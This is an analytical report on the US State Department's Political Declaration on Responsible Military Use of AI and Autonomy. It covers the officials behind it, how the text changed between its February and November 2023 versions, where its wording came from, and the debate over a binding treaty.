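# The US State Department and the Political Declaration on Military AI under Bonnie Jenkins

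## The Declaration and the officials responsible for it

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page, non-binding statement of how governments should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces. The United States launched it in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Bonnie Jenkins, then Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, announced the launch. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quoted her inviting all states to join in "implementing international norms". A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, and it can influence states without being law. The State Department then urged other governments to endorse the Declaration, and in March 2024 it convened the first plenary of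 endorsing states.

### What endorsement means

To endorse the Declaration, a government only has to say publicly that it supports it. In their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that endorsement neither changes a state's existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. They say they wrote the commentary to promote the Declaration, so it is best read as an insider's account of what the American side meant, an interpretation that other endorsing states never agreed to.

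A state that joins a treaty accepts obligations under international law, and in the United States the Senate must first give its consent. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who worked on the Declaration under Jenkins, said the administration supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but could not ratify it "just as a sole executive decision". She said that pressing ahead without a change in Congress would only repeat a stalemate of many years. The Declaration needed no Senate vote. It also has no clause on verification or withdrawal and no body to hear complaints, though these are common in arms control treaties. A government that endorsed the Declaration and then ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

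International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, covers an army's use of AI whether or not its government has endorsed the Declaration.

### The November 2023 text

The Declaration's verbs are a fair guide to how much weight each part carries. "Must" appears only in the opening paragraph, and only for compliance with international law that already applies. The ten measures that follow all use "should", and the closing commitments use "will".

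Besides the point about law, the opening paragraph states that military use of AI needs to be accountable and to operate within a responsible human chain of command and control. States should weigh risks against benefits and minimize unintended bias and accidents. These principles apply to "military AI capabilities", a deliberately broad term. As Steene and Jenks explain, it includes weapons, tools that help commanders decide, systems that fuse intelligence data, and software for payroll, recruitment and promotion. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz gave the administrative example of the US Army trying out AI to assemble the files that promotion boards read.

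The first three measures, lettered A to C, concern institutions. Military organisations should adopt the principles and put them into practice. States should take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI within their legal obligations, and should consider how AI might help to protect civilians. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of capabilities with high-consequence applications, including weapons. Steene and Jenks point out that this last measure leaves out use, which other measures address. Their model for this measure is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive does not ban any weapon, but for most autonomous weapons, Horowitz explained, it requires several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the system before development and again before fielding.

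Under Measures E and G, personnel should exercise appropriate care, and those who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits. The training is partly meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and follow its recommendations without thinking.

The remaining five measures are closer to engineering:

- **Bias (D).** States should act to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks defend both qualifiers. Some bias is deliberate, as when an army wants its screening software to favour officers from a branch that is short of them, and nobody can eliminate the unintended kind altogether.
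- **Auditability (F).** A military's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources and design procedures behind a system. Steene and Jenks are explicit that this gives outsiders no right to look.
- **Defined uses (H).** Each capability should have an explicit, well-defined use and a design to match. Stewart described the danger as a military designing an AI system for one purpose and then moving it to another setting with no change to the system.
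- **Testing (I).** Safety, security and effectiveness need rigorous testing across the whole life cycle. Where a system goes on learning in service, states should check that critical safety features have not degraded.
- **Safeguards (J).** States should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The safeguard may itself be autonomous: Steene and Jenks cite the self-destruct systems on space launch vehicles, which react faster than a human controller could.

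Six of the ten measures contain some form of the word "appropriate". Steene and Jenks read it as calling for stricter testing and stronger safeguards where failure would have worse consequences. That is sensible enough for a text that has to cover both missiles and payroll. But each government decides for itself how strict to be, and nothing in the Declaration allows another state to dispute that decision.

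After the measures come the things endorsing states say they will do. There are six:

1. implement the measures in their own development, deployment and use of military AI;
2. make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
3. support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use;
4. continue discussions with one another;
5. promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add to them;
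6. engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums, without prejudice to talks already going on there.

Published counts of the Declaration's provisions vary. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by the University of Maryland, which co-hosted the plenary, gives ten principles and seven other commitments, but the November text has only six of these commitments. Descriptions from early 2023 mention twelve practices because they refer to the February version. The second of the six commitments matters most to anyone outside government because it is the only one that obliges a state, even if only politically, to publish anything about its own conduct.

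The Declaration closes with working definitions that would probably be too loose for a treaty. It describes AI as a machine's capacity to do things that would normally take human intelligence, and autonomy as a matter of degree, in which a system keeps running once activated without a person stepping in again. The endorsing states acknowledge that both concepts can be interpreted in different ways.

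### The officials in charge

The Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security is among the State Department's most senior officials. The U.S. State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* describes the post as overseeing the negotiation, implementation and verification of security agreements, directing export control policy and advising the President and the Secretary of State. Three bureaus reported to Jenkins, and the Declaration was one of her many responsibilities. She held the office from July 2021 to December 2024, according to the American Academy of Diplomacy's *Bonnie Jenkins*, and from May 2023 she also led the department's work on AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom.

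From 1990 to 1998, Jenkins was a lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where she advised delegations negotiating treaties and worked to secure the Senate's consent to them. Later, under President Obama, she was the State Department's lead for all four Nuclear Security Summits and promoted the Global Health Security Agenda, a group of countries, international organisations, charities and companies that helps states prevent and detect outbreaks of disease. Building coalitions around a shared programme in this way was much closer to what the Declaration required than her treaty work was. In her opening remarks at her Senate confirmation hearing, *Statement of Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins* (Jenkins, 2021), she had already called for norms of responsible behaviour in outer space and supported "voluntary, non-binding norms" in cyberspace. She referred twice to threats from emerging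 technologies but never mentioned AI by name.

One of Jenkins's three bureaus handled the daily work, and Stewart led it as Assistant Secretary from April 2022 to January 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart* records that she had been a State Department lawyer from 2002 and the lead lawyer on the 2013 agreement with Russia to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Between 2015 and 2017 she supervised the Bureau's Office of Emerging Security Challenges. That office handled the security implications of AI, according to *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Stewart's principal deputy was Paul Dean, a career official who had run the US Treaty Office and served as legal adviser to the delegation that negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, according to Sandia National Laboratories'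 *Paul Dean*. All three of the senior diplomats behind this non-binding text had therefore been treaty lawyers.

Their Pentagon counterparts worked in the policy office of the Secretary of Defense. Sasha Baker headed that office when the revised text came out. In Vergun's Pentagon news item, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, she presented the Declaration as building on more than a decade of Defense Department policy. Horowitz, who worked under her, had joined from the University of Pennsylvania in April 2022 to work on emerging capabilities and was a deputy assistant secretary by January 2024. Steene worked in the same office. Stewart gave the keynote on the first day of the plenary, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, gave the keynote on the second.

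Who wrote the Declaration is less clear. The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile of Horowitz after his return to the university, names him as its author. Horowitz told the CSIS audience that it was a collaboration across the US government, and Steene and Jenks credit a number of people in both departments, along with allies and partners. These two accounts from inside the Pentagon agree with each other, while the university has a reason to give its own professor generous credit. Horowitz may well have written much of the Declaration, but the evidence does not support calling him the sole author.

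### The Bureau's change of name

When the Declaration first appeared, Stewart's bureau was called the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The State Department renamed it the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability on 13 November 2023. The official announcement, quoted in Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed*, gave the Bureau key responsibilities on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and a leading role in promoting norms of responsible behaviour for AI, cyberspace and outer space. The article, by a retired US Air Force colonel, adds a blunter explanation, that states had suspended or left so many arms control treaties that there was far less compliance to verify.

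The U.S. State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* traces the Bureau back to a Bureau of Verification and Compliance set up in December 1999. Every later name had kept the word "verification". The department dropped it on the same day that it issued a press release promoting the Declaration, which contains nothing to verify.

The Bureau kept its new name for less than two years. In July 2025 the next administration merged it with its nonproliferation counterpart and gave AI-related threats to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. Thomas DiNanno, who now holds Jenkins's old post, described these changes to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026).

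### The setting in early 2023

Governments were already discussing one part of this subject, lethal autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts had met since 2016 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but made little headway after that. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and its members could not agree even on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, a clear majority of states wanted a legally binding instrument. The United States was among those opposed. It preferred statements of how existing law applies to such weapons, and in 2021 it had proposed a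 non-binding code of conduct.

The pattern continued after the Declaration's launch. In May 2023 the United States and six other countries proposed draft articles to the group, based on points it had already agreed by consensus. The group adopted neither these nor the rival proposals from other states, and settled for four conclusions about compliance with existing law. By then some governments and campaigners wanted to move the subject to the UN General Assembly or a stand-alone conference, where no single state would have a veto.

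The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, suited Washington better than a forum where most participants wanted new law on weapons, because they negotiate no treaties and cover all military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first one in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. About 25 panels were open to the public, and representatives of 80 states met in private on the second day. The organisers had not invited Russia. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026).

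The first summit produced its own document, which is easily confused with the Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) announced a joint appeal on responsible military AI, supported by 57 states, including China and the United States. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but were not listed as supporters. The Call to Action encourages dialogue and the sharing of good practice, but contains few concrete measures. The Declaration, which Jenkins presented at the same event, was a separate American text that was more specific and more demanding. Neither document refers to the other.

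Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons criticized the Declaration. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for one. The campaign's complaint has some force as an account of American motives, since the United States did oppose a binding instrument. The text gives it less support, because an endorsing state remains free to pursue a treaty and the sixth commitment in the November version expressly leaves talks elsewhere unaffected. At the summit in The Hague, no other government had yet endorsed the Declaration. Jenkins said there that it was still a US document and that Washington would keep seeking comments from other states.

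## What the two published texts show about the drafting

The revision after the launch in The Hague happened almost entirely out of public view. On 30 October 2023, the American Society of International Law's survey, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, still described a declaration with twelve practices and no announced endorsers. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that more than thirty states had endorsed it. The State Department's November launch statement, also titled *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, promoted "ten concrete measures" without mentioning that there had once been twelve.

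### From twelve practices to ten measures

*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduces all twelve February practices in full. Two of them are missing from the list in the November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The drafters deleted the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions into the closing commitments. They kept the other ten as separate practices but reordered them and changed the wording of all but the one on defined uses.

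| February practice, in order | Place in November | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal compliance | B | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; "only" went; new sentence on protecting civilians |
| 2. Human control over nuclear weapons employment | None | Deleted |
| 3. Senior oversight | C | "All" high-consequence capabilities lost the "all"; officials now oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
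| 4. Principles for the armed forces | A | "Adopt, publish, and implement" lost "publish" |
| 5. Care by personnel | E | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" went |
| 6. Bias | D | "Deliberate steps" became "proactive steps" |
| 7. Auditability | F | "Transparent" added, along with a limit to the state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
| 8. Training | G | Automation bias added |
| 9. Defined uses | H | None |
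| 10. Testing | I | Monitoring of self-learning systems became an example of how to check them |
| 11. Safeguards | J | The ability to shut a system down became an example of a safeguard |
| 12. Continued discussions | Fourth and fifth commitments | Clause on exports deleted |

The revision kept the commitment to continue discussions, as the last row shows. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mistakenly wrote in an early comparison of the two versions that the revision had "completely abandoned" this commitment (*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, 2024). The revision did drop a line asking states to consider how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI. That was a real loss, because an arms exporter's choices affect how other countries' forces use AI as well as its own. Neither the launch statement nor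 the commentary by Steene and Jenks gives a reason for the removal.

Depp was too generous in judging every change apart from the nuclear one to be either an improvement or very minor. Under the February text, states were to build military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaved, but the November text makes that ability one of a range of "appropriate safeguards" from which a state might choose. The word "appropriate" appears in six of the ten surviving provisions in November, up from three in February. The drafters also softened the introduction, where measures that had applied "across the life cycle" of a system now apply "at relevant stages" of it.

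Other edits strengthened the text. The opening paragraph of the February *Political Declaration* required only that the use of AI in armed conflict comply with international humanitarian law. In the November version, all military use of AI, including uses such as peacetime surveillance, must comply with all applicable international law. The safeguards now address "failures" instead of "serious failures". States no longer need to publish their principles under Measure A, but they commit at the end of the declaration to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures. Inside Unmanned Systems' summary of the February commitments includes a public commitment to the practices but no such reporting.

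### "Effective" and "appropriate" steps

The wording of the provision on legal compliance changed between the two texts. In February, states were to take "effective steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that their military AI "will only be used" consistently with international law. The November text replaced "effective" with "appropriate" and dropped "only".

"Effective" is a test of results. Suppose a government's lawyers approve a targeting system and the system then contributes to a series of unlawful strikes. The government would struggle to argue that its steps had been effective, but it could still argue that they had been appropriate, because it had done the sort of review a careful military does. The loss of "only" matters less because, on a strict reading, a system that soldiers use unlawfully even once has not been used consistently with the law. Still, "only" made it plain that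 the aim was no unlawful use at all, while the later wording could be read as describing what normally happens.

The revision changed the political standard for judging a government's precautions, but not the law. An attack that was unlawful in February was still unlawful in November, whatever steps the government had taken beforehand. Both versions give legal review as just one example of such a step. Steene and Jenks suggest others, such as training in the law of war and a system for reporting violations, and point to the Pentagon's law-of-war programme as a model. There is a decent argument for the softer standard, since no government can guarantee that its forces will never misuse a system, but that argument appears in neither the launch statement nor the commentary.

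The same measure gained a sentence under which states should consider how AI could strengthen their implementation of humanitarian law and improve the protection of "civilians and civilian objects". Steene and Jenks read this as going beyond what the law requires. The sentence may well have come from the State Department. According to the American Society of International Law's survey, Stewart told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in May 2023, in very similar terms, that AI could help strengthen the law's protections for civilians and civilian objects. The idea was therefore already circulating at the State Department six months before the revised text appeared, though an ally could still have asked for the sentence.

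### The missing nuclear provision

The second of the February practices called on states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had already used the same words. The three governments were making a promise about their own arsenals in that paper, and the Declaration turned it into advice to every state, including the large majority that have no nuclear weapons.

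The provision therefore had a different origin from most of the text. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* noted on the day of the launch that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Jenkins's side of the State Department dealt with nuclear diplomacy, so it is the most likely source of the idea. But the Pentagon had made a similar pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, so it would have had no trouble accepting the clause.

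The documented reason for the deletion is thin. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that American consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion", citing Jenkins's remarks at the launch event on 13 November 2023. She was still publicly defending the provision in September 2023, so Washington either dropped it late or had already dropped it without saying so.

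According to Depp, who names no source, many of the allies objected because they did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on their use. This is plausible, as the countries that endorsed the declaration in November included Austria and Ireland, both parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But states without nuclear weapons cannot all have shared this objection. In September 2024 more than 60 countries, only four of them nuclear-armed, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* at the second REAIM summit, and Su and colleagues point out that the *Blueprint* repeats the 2022 wording. Perhaps some governments found those words easier to accept in a summit document than in an American one.

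The deletion had little short-term effect, because the only nuclear-armed states among the November endorsers were the United States, Britain and France, and all three had already made the promise. But Washington lost a way to secure it from other nuclear powers that might endorse later. Depp mentions India, Pakistan and Israel, and proposes taking the issue instead to the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

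Stewart's deputy, Paul Dean, said much the same. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), held that May, a journalist asked about human decision-making in talks with China. Dean replied that only a human would ever decide to use nuclear weapons, that the United States had publicly made this commitment with Britain and France, and that it would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He presented this commitment as separate from the Declaration, which he had discussed at length earlier in the briefing.

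Dean's version was also narrower than the original. The 2022 wording covers actions that *inform* a nuclear decision, which would include analysing the warning data that leaders rely on. If an AI system misread radar signals and reported a nonexistent attack, a president who then ordered a launch would still have made the decision personally. That would satisfy Dean's formula, but it would break the 2022 promise if no human had helped assess the warning. Presidents Biden and Xi likewise spoke only of the "decision" when they affirmed the principle in November 2024. The wider idea has survived in American policy. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that in May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

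### Pentagon and NATO sources

Most of the other practices came from the Defense Department. In written answers to the trade publication Breaking Defense in March 2023, the U.S. State Department (2023) said that the Declaration "builds on existing U.S. Defense Department policy and practice" and that the United States had already committed itself to all of the practices in its first version.

The drafters drew mainly on five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They took the practices on well-defined uses and life-cycle testing from the reliability principle, the ability to detect unintended consequences and shut down a misbehaving system from governability, and the auditable methods and data sources from traceability. In places they did little more than replace "the Department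 will" with "States should".

The wording on bias is the easiest to trace, because Steene and Jenks quote the earlier texts. The Pentagon's principle was to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and the February practice kept those words. The November measure instead uses "proactive steps", as NATO's 2021 principles do. Depp thinks the new adjective shows a concern with fixing bias before it appears, but it seems more likely that the word was chosen because NATO had already approved it. Of the 45 governments that joined the United States in the November launch statement, 28 were NATO members.

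The words "unintended" and "minimize" were already in the Pentagon's principle and in NATO's before they appeared in the Declaration. Steene and Jenks justify both carefully, and give race, religion and sex as examples of biases that a military would want to remove. Their commentary explains why American officials were content with this language in 2023, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a record of a negotiation over the wording.

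The change on auditability is less clear-cut. Depp credits the revision with strengthening accountability by requiring methods to be transparent as well as auditable. The Pentagon's 2020 principle had already used both words, so the Americans may simply have restored their own wording. But the revision also limited transparency and auditability to a state's own defence personnel. The February practice had not specified who should be able to audit a system, so an outside critic could at least have argued for a wider reading.

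The Pentagon had updated Directive 3000.09, the model for senior oversight, three weeks before the launch. The directive was also the best-known source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Americans had used for years in the autonomous weapons talks. The phrase's removal from the practice on care by personnel is therefore surprising, and the commentary does not mention it. Many other governments preferred the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", and the drafters may have left out both to avoid the argument, though this is a guess. The practice retains "appropriate care", which Steene and Jenks explain with a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which developers should consider risks from the start of a project and reduce them, while still allowing AI development "at the pace the Department needs".

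### State, the Pentagon and the allies

The Pentagon's influence on the substance is the best established of the three, because its earlier documents are public and the borrowing is often word for word. This does not prove that Pentagon officials drafted the text, since diplomats could have copied the principles themselves, and Steene and Jenks credit people in both departments. The State Department's contribution is harder to isolate. It issued the text and ran the consultations, and judging by their subject matter, the nuclear clause and the commitments to further talks look like the work of diplomats.

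The deletion of the nuclear language is the only change with an official explanation that involves the allies. NATO's word "proactive" also hints at their influence. Steene and Jenks thank allies and partners among those responsible for "the Declaration and endorsements", but a government could have earned those thanks by recruiting its neighbours without changing the text. Depp attributes most of the edits to haggling over individual words among the countries that signed. Much haggling probably did take place, but he does not say which government wanted which word.

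The two published texts do not show why the later one says "appropriate steps." A cautious ally might have insisted on the phrase as a condition of endorsing the Declaration, or American lawyers might have had second thoughts about a promise that their own forces would have to keep. Only the intermediate drafts or the governments' written comments would show which. The published texts also do not show which requests Washington refused. For example, a government might have asked for a ban on certain autonomous weapons and endorsed the Declaration without one.

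## The strategy in official speeches and interviews

American officials explained the Declaration to different audiences. Jenkins spoke to ministers in The Hague, to the US government's broadcaster in New York and to a university audience in Wellington. Stewart gave two interviews in the weeks after the plenary, and Dean took questions from journalists across the Asia-Pacific. They were all promoting a policy, so their statements are good evidence of the case the State Department wanted to make but weaker evidence of the reasons for its choices.

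### Jenkins in The Hague, New York and Wellington

On 16 February 2023, Jenkins told the summit in The Hague that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed". According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, she meant that efforts to gain AI's benefits had to go together with safe behaviour that respects the law of war. She assumed that armed forces would adopt AI quickly.

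Jenkins also gave a humanitarian reason for welcoming military AI. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) quotes her as saying that AI "will increase accuracy and precision in the use of force" and so strengthen the law's protections for civilians. Stewart later said that AI "could" do this, which is easier to defend because a more precise system may spare civilians in each strike but may also let an army carry out many more strikes.

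From the start, officials presented the Declaration as a first step. Jenkins said in The Hague that it could be "a focal point for international cooperation", Corder reported in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* for the Associated Press. On the same day, State Department spokesman Vedant Patel spoke of "beginning a process of building international consensus", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. In August, Aud-Frances McKernan, a US diplomat in Geneva, called it a "launch pad for sustained dialogue".

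In September 2023, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, Jenkins explained how a voluntary text might come to influence states. *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, an editorial from the government-funded Voice of America, quotes her describing the Declaration as principles that countries "should consider and keep in mind". She said even states without nuclear weapons should adopt the principle of human control over such weapons, because wide adoption would "make it a real norm for all countries".

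The nuclear provision she used as an example had been removed from the text by November. In April, a commentary in Lawfare had predicted that countries would agree on the principle relatively easily, because none had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches.

Jenkins described the Declaration more tentatively in a speech at Victoria University of Wellington on 8 March 2024, less than two weeks before the plenary. In The Hague she had spoken of an obligation to create "strong norms of responsible behavior". In Wellington she said the Declaration offered a foundation for a dialogue on what responsible use "really means" (Jenkins 2024, *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together*). This is a smaller claim, but it is compatible with the first, because governments that have promised to take "appropriate" steps still have to work out what those steps are.

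The Declaration took up one paragraph of that speech. Jenkins listed it among her nonproliferation achievements, alongside a group of governments that coordinate ships and aircraft against illicit oil shipments to North Korea, and a code of conduct on export controls and human rights. Twenty-six states had subscribed to the code and had also held a plenary. She closed by saying that the solutions to current problems "are no longer just the traditional mechanisms". For her office, the Declaration was one use of a method it was also applying elsewhere, which was to gather willing governments around a set of commitments and then convene them.

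### Reasons for a voluntary text

Stewart gave the fullest defence of the declaration's non-binding form in her interview with Arms Control Today on 4 April 2024. The magazine belongs to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. One of the two interviewers was the association's executive director, Daryl Kimball, who on the day of the declaration's launch had called for treaty negotiations. When they asked whether she saw a place for a legally binding agreement, she answered "Eventually, yes", if states could agree on the best path.

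One reason she gave was that AI evolves so quickly that a treaty might tie states to outdated rules. Her own example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, weakened this argument, because the convention allows its members to update its lists of chemicals and a treaty on AI could have a similar procedure.

Stewart's argument about definitions was better. States have no standard definition of AI, and she compared the problem to a treaty on space weapons that Russia and China have promoted for years without an accepted definition of a space weapon. The lack of a definition is a serious obstacle to a treaty on all military AI. The campaigners, however, wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) described as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather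 than human inputs". Governments in Geneva argued over that description too, but they would not need to define AI first.

Stewart also wanted any legal commitment to come with a way to check compliance. Her model was the American campaign against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. About 155 countries had supported a UN resolution on the subject, and 37 had gone further with a national statement or domestic legislation. She hoped this support would eventually make a binding agreement easier to reach.

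AI is the harder case because other countries cannot see whether a defence ministry tested its software properly or trained the people who use it. With a missile, as Stewart said, they can see it rise from the earth and create debris in space. If a treaty on military AI has to wait until testing and training are just as visible, it may take a very long time.

The State Department had already set out its position on autonomous weapons in written answers to Breaking Defense on 2 March 2023. It said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty because governments disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. Starting a negotiation "likely to fail" would be irresponsible, it said, and governments that wanted a treaty should support the American proposal in Geneva on how existing law applies, if only as an intermediate step. A year later Stewart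 denied that the United States was "pushing back on legally binding instruments", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 answers.

These explanations omit some likely reasons. When the interviewers asked Stewart why the AI text was not binding, she did not mention Congress, which was her explanation for the stalled test ban treaty, or any wish to keep American options open. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, a report on the plenary, observed that the United States, its allies and its adversaries would all like "some leeway" to develop autonomous weapons. At least one of these considerations probably influenced the choice of a non-binding text, though this is an inference and no official said so.

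### Rules for all military AI

The department said the Declaration went beyond weapons because armed forces use AI for many other purposes, while the Geneva talks cover only weapons. In written answers, it called the Declaration "complementary to, but independent of" those talks.

Dean expanded on this point for his Asia-Pacific audience in May 2024. When a journalist in Bangkok asked about AI in maritime surveillance, he replied that the measure on defined uses would apply there too. According to the State Department transcript, he called the Declaration's measures "meta rules", which apply to any technology or task. Stewart illustrated the same measure for Breaking Defense with everyday examples. Courts had fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and her children had tried and failed to get it to do their homework. She said the risks in a military setting are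 "catastrophic".

The wide scope gave the Americans something to discuss with governments that have no plans for autonomous weapons. It also lets the Declaration cover systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover at all, an issue that came up when Arms Control Today asked Stewart about Lavender. According to press reports, Israel was using this AI system to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. The Declaration's provisions on training and automation bias apply directly to a system that proposes targets and leaves the attack to people.

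The interviewers asked Stewart whether the reports about Lavender described the kind of automation bias that the Declaration said states should avoid, and told her that she did not have to judge whether the reports were accurate. She replied that automation bias was something "we would hope countries can take steps to prevent", and that she could not speak to the reports. Diplomats seldom criticise a partner's military operations in an interview, but the Declaration's principle has limited force if the government that wrote it will not apply it to a named case.

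### A coalition from every region

A journalist in Kuala Lumpur asked Dean how Washington decided which Indo-Pacific countries to approach first, and whether a country's prospects of joining part of AUKUS made a difference. Dean replied that the endorsing states came from every UN regional group and were at different stages in their use of military AI. He said this was "by design", because the measures were meant to reflect "a genuine international consensus". He gave no criteria for choosing countries and did not address AUKUS.

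He had recently led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam, and he told the journalists he thought governments like these were attracted by a rare chance to shape the rules for a revolutionary technology while it was still new. Asked whether Southeast Asian countries had requested American help in adopting military AI, he said that the work on the Declaration was not meant to build "any specific technical capacity", although it would help states carry out the measures.

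Earlier official statements had been less inclusive. In 2023, VOA's *The Future of Military AI Use*, another government editorial, promised work with "like-minded stakeholders". The written answers of March 2023 contrasted American transparency with "the opaque policies of Russia and China". Comparing the United States favorably with its rivals can make it harder to establish a norm for every country, because a government that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing has reason to hesitate over a text that is also used to criticize one of them. Dean left the comparison out when he promoted the Declaration in Asia.

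### Private talks and a separate civilian track

After the plenary, Stewart told Breaking Defense that the process was limited to governments so that they could discuss "the challenges that they're experiencing" and the practical side of putting the measures into effect. Stewart contrasted it with the United Nations, which brings together all countries on all issues, and the REAIM summits, which include campaigners and other outsiders. The reporter accurately described the Declaration's meetings as "behind closed doors."

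Her reason is plausible, since a defence official is more likely to admit that a system failed its tests if no campaigner or journalist is in the room. But the people with the most interest in exposing a government that ignores the Declaration cannot hear what it tells the other governments. Mortelmans, whom the reporter interviewed alongside Stewart, insisted that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and was about what states do. With the talks closed, outsiders have to rely on what each government chooses to publish.

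Officials also kept military AI out of their diplomacy on civilian AI. In the same week as the plenary, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-led resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Before the vote, an unnamed senior official told reporters that leaving out military uses had been "a purposeful choice" to help reach consensus, according to Breaking Defense. The official added that there were "ample places" to discuss military uses, including elsewhere in the UN. Stewart welcomed the resolution and hoped that the civilian and military discussions would inform each other.

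This was the frankest explanation, since it implied that military AI would have put the consensus at risk. The separation also let the United States avoid an argument about autonomous weapons in a body where most states favoured a treaty, though no official gave that as a motive.

### The case for a treaty

In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), issued on the day of the launch, Michael Klare called the American principles "comprehensive and commendable" but objected to the lack of enforcement. He argued that any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity".

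Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) focused on the Declaration's omissions. The Declaration does not prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control or systems that target human beings. It also sets no limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area or with how much force. The campaign pointed out that the United States and five allies had already accepted in Geneva that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It therefore considered the Declaration a step backwards from the US position.

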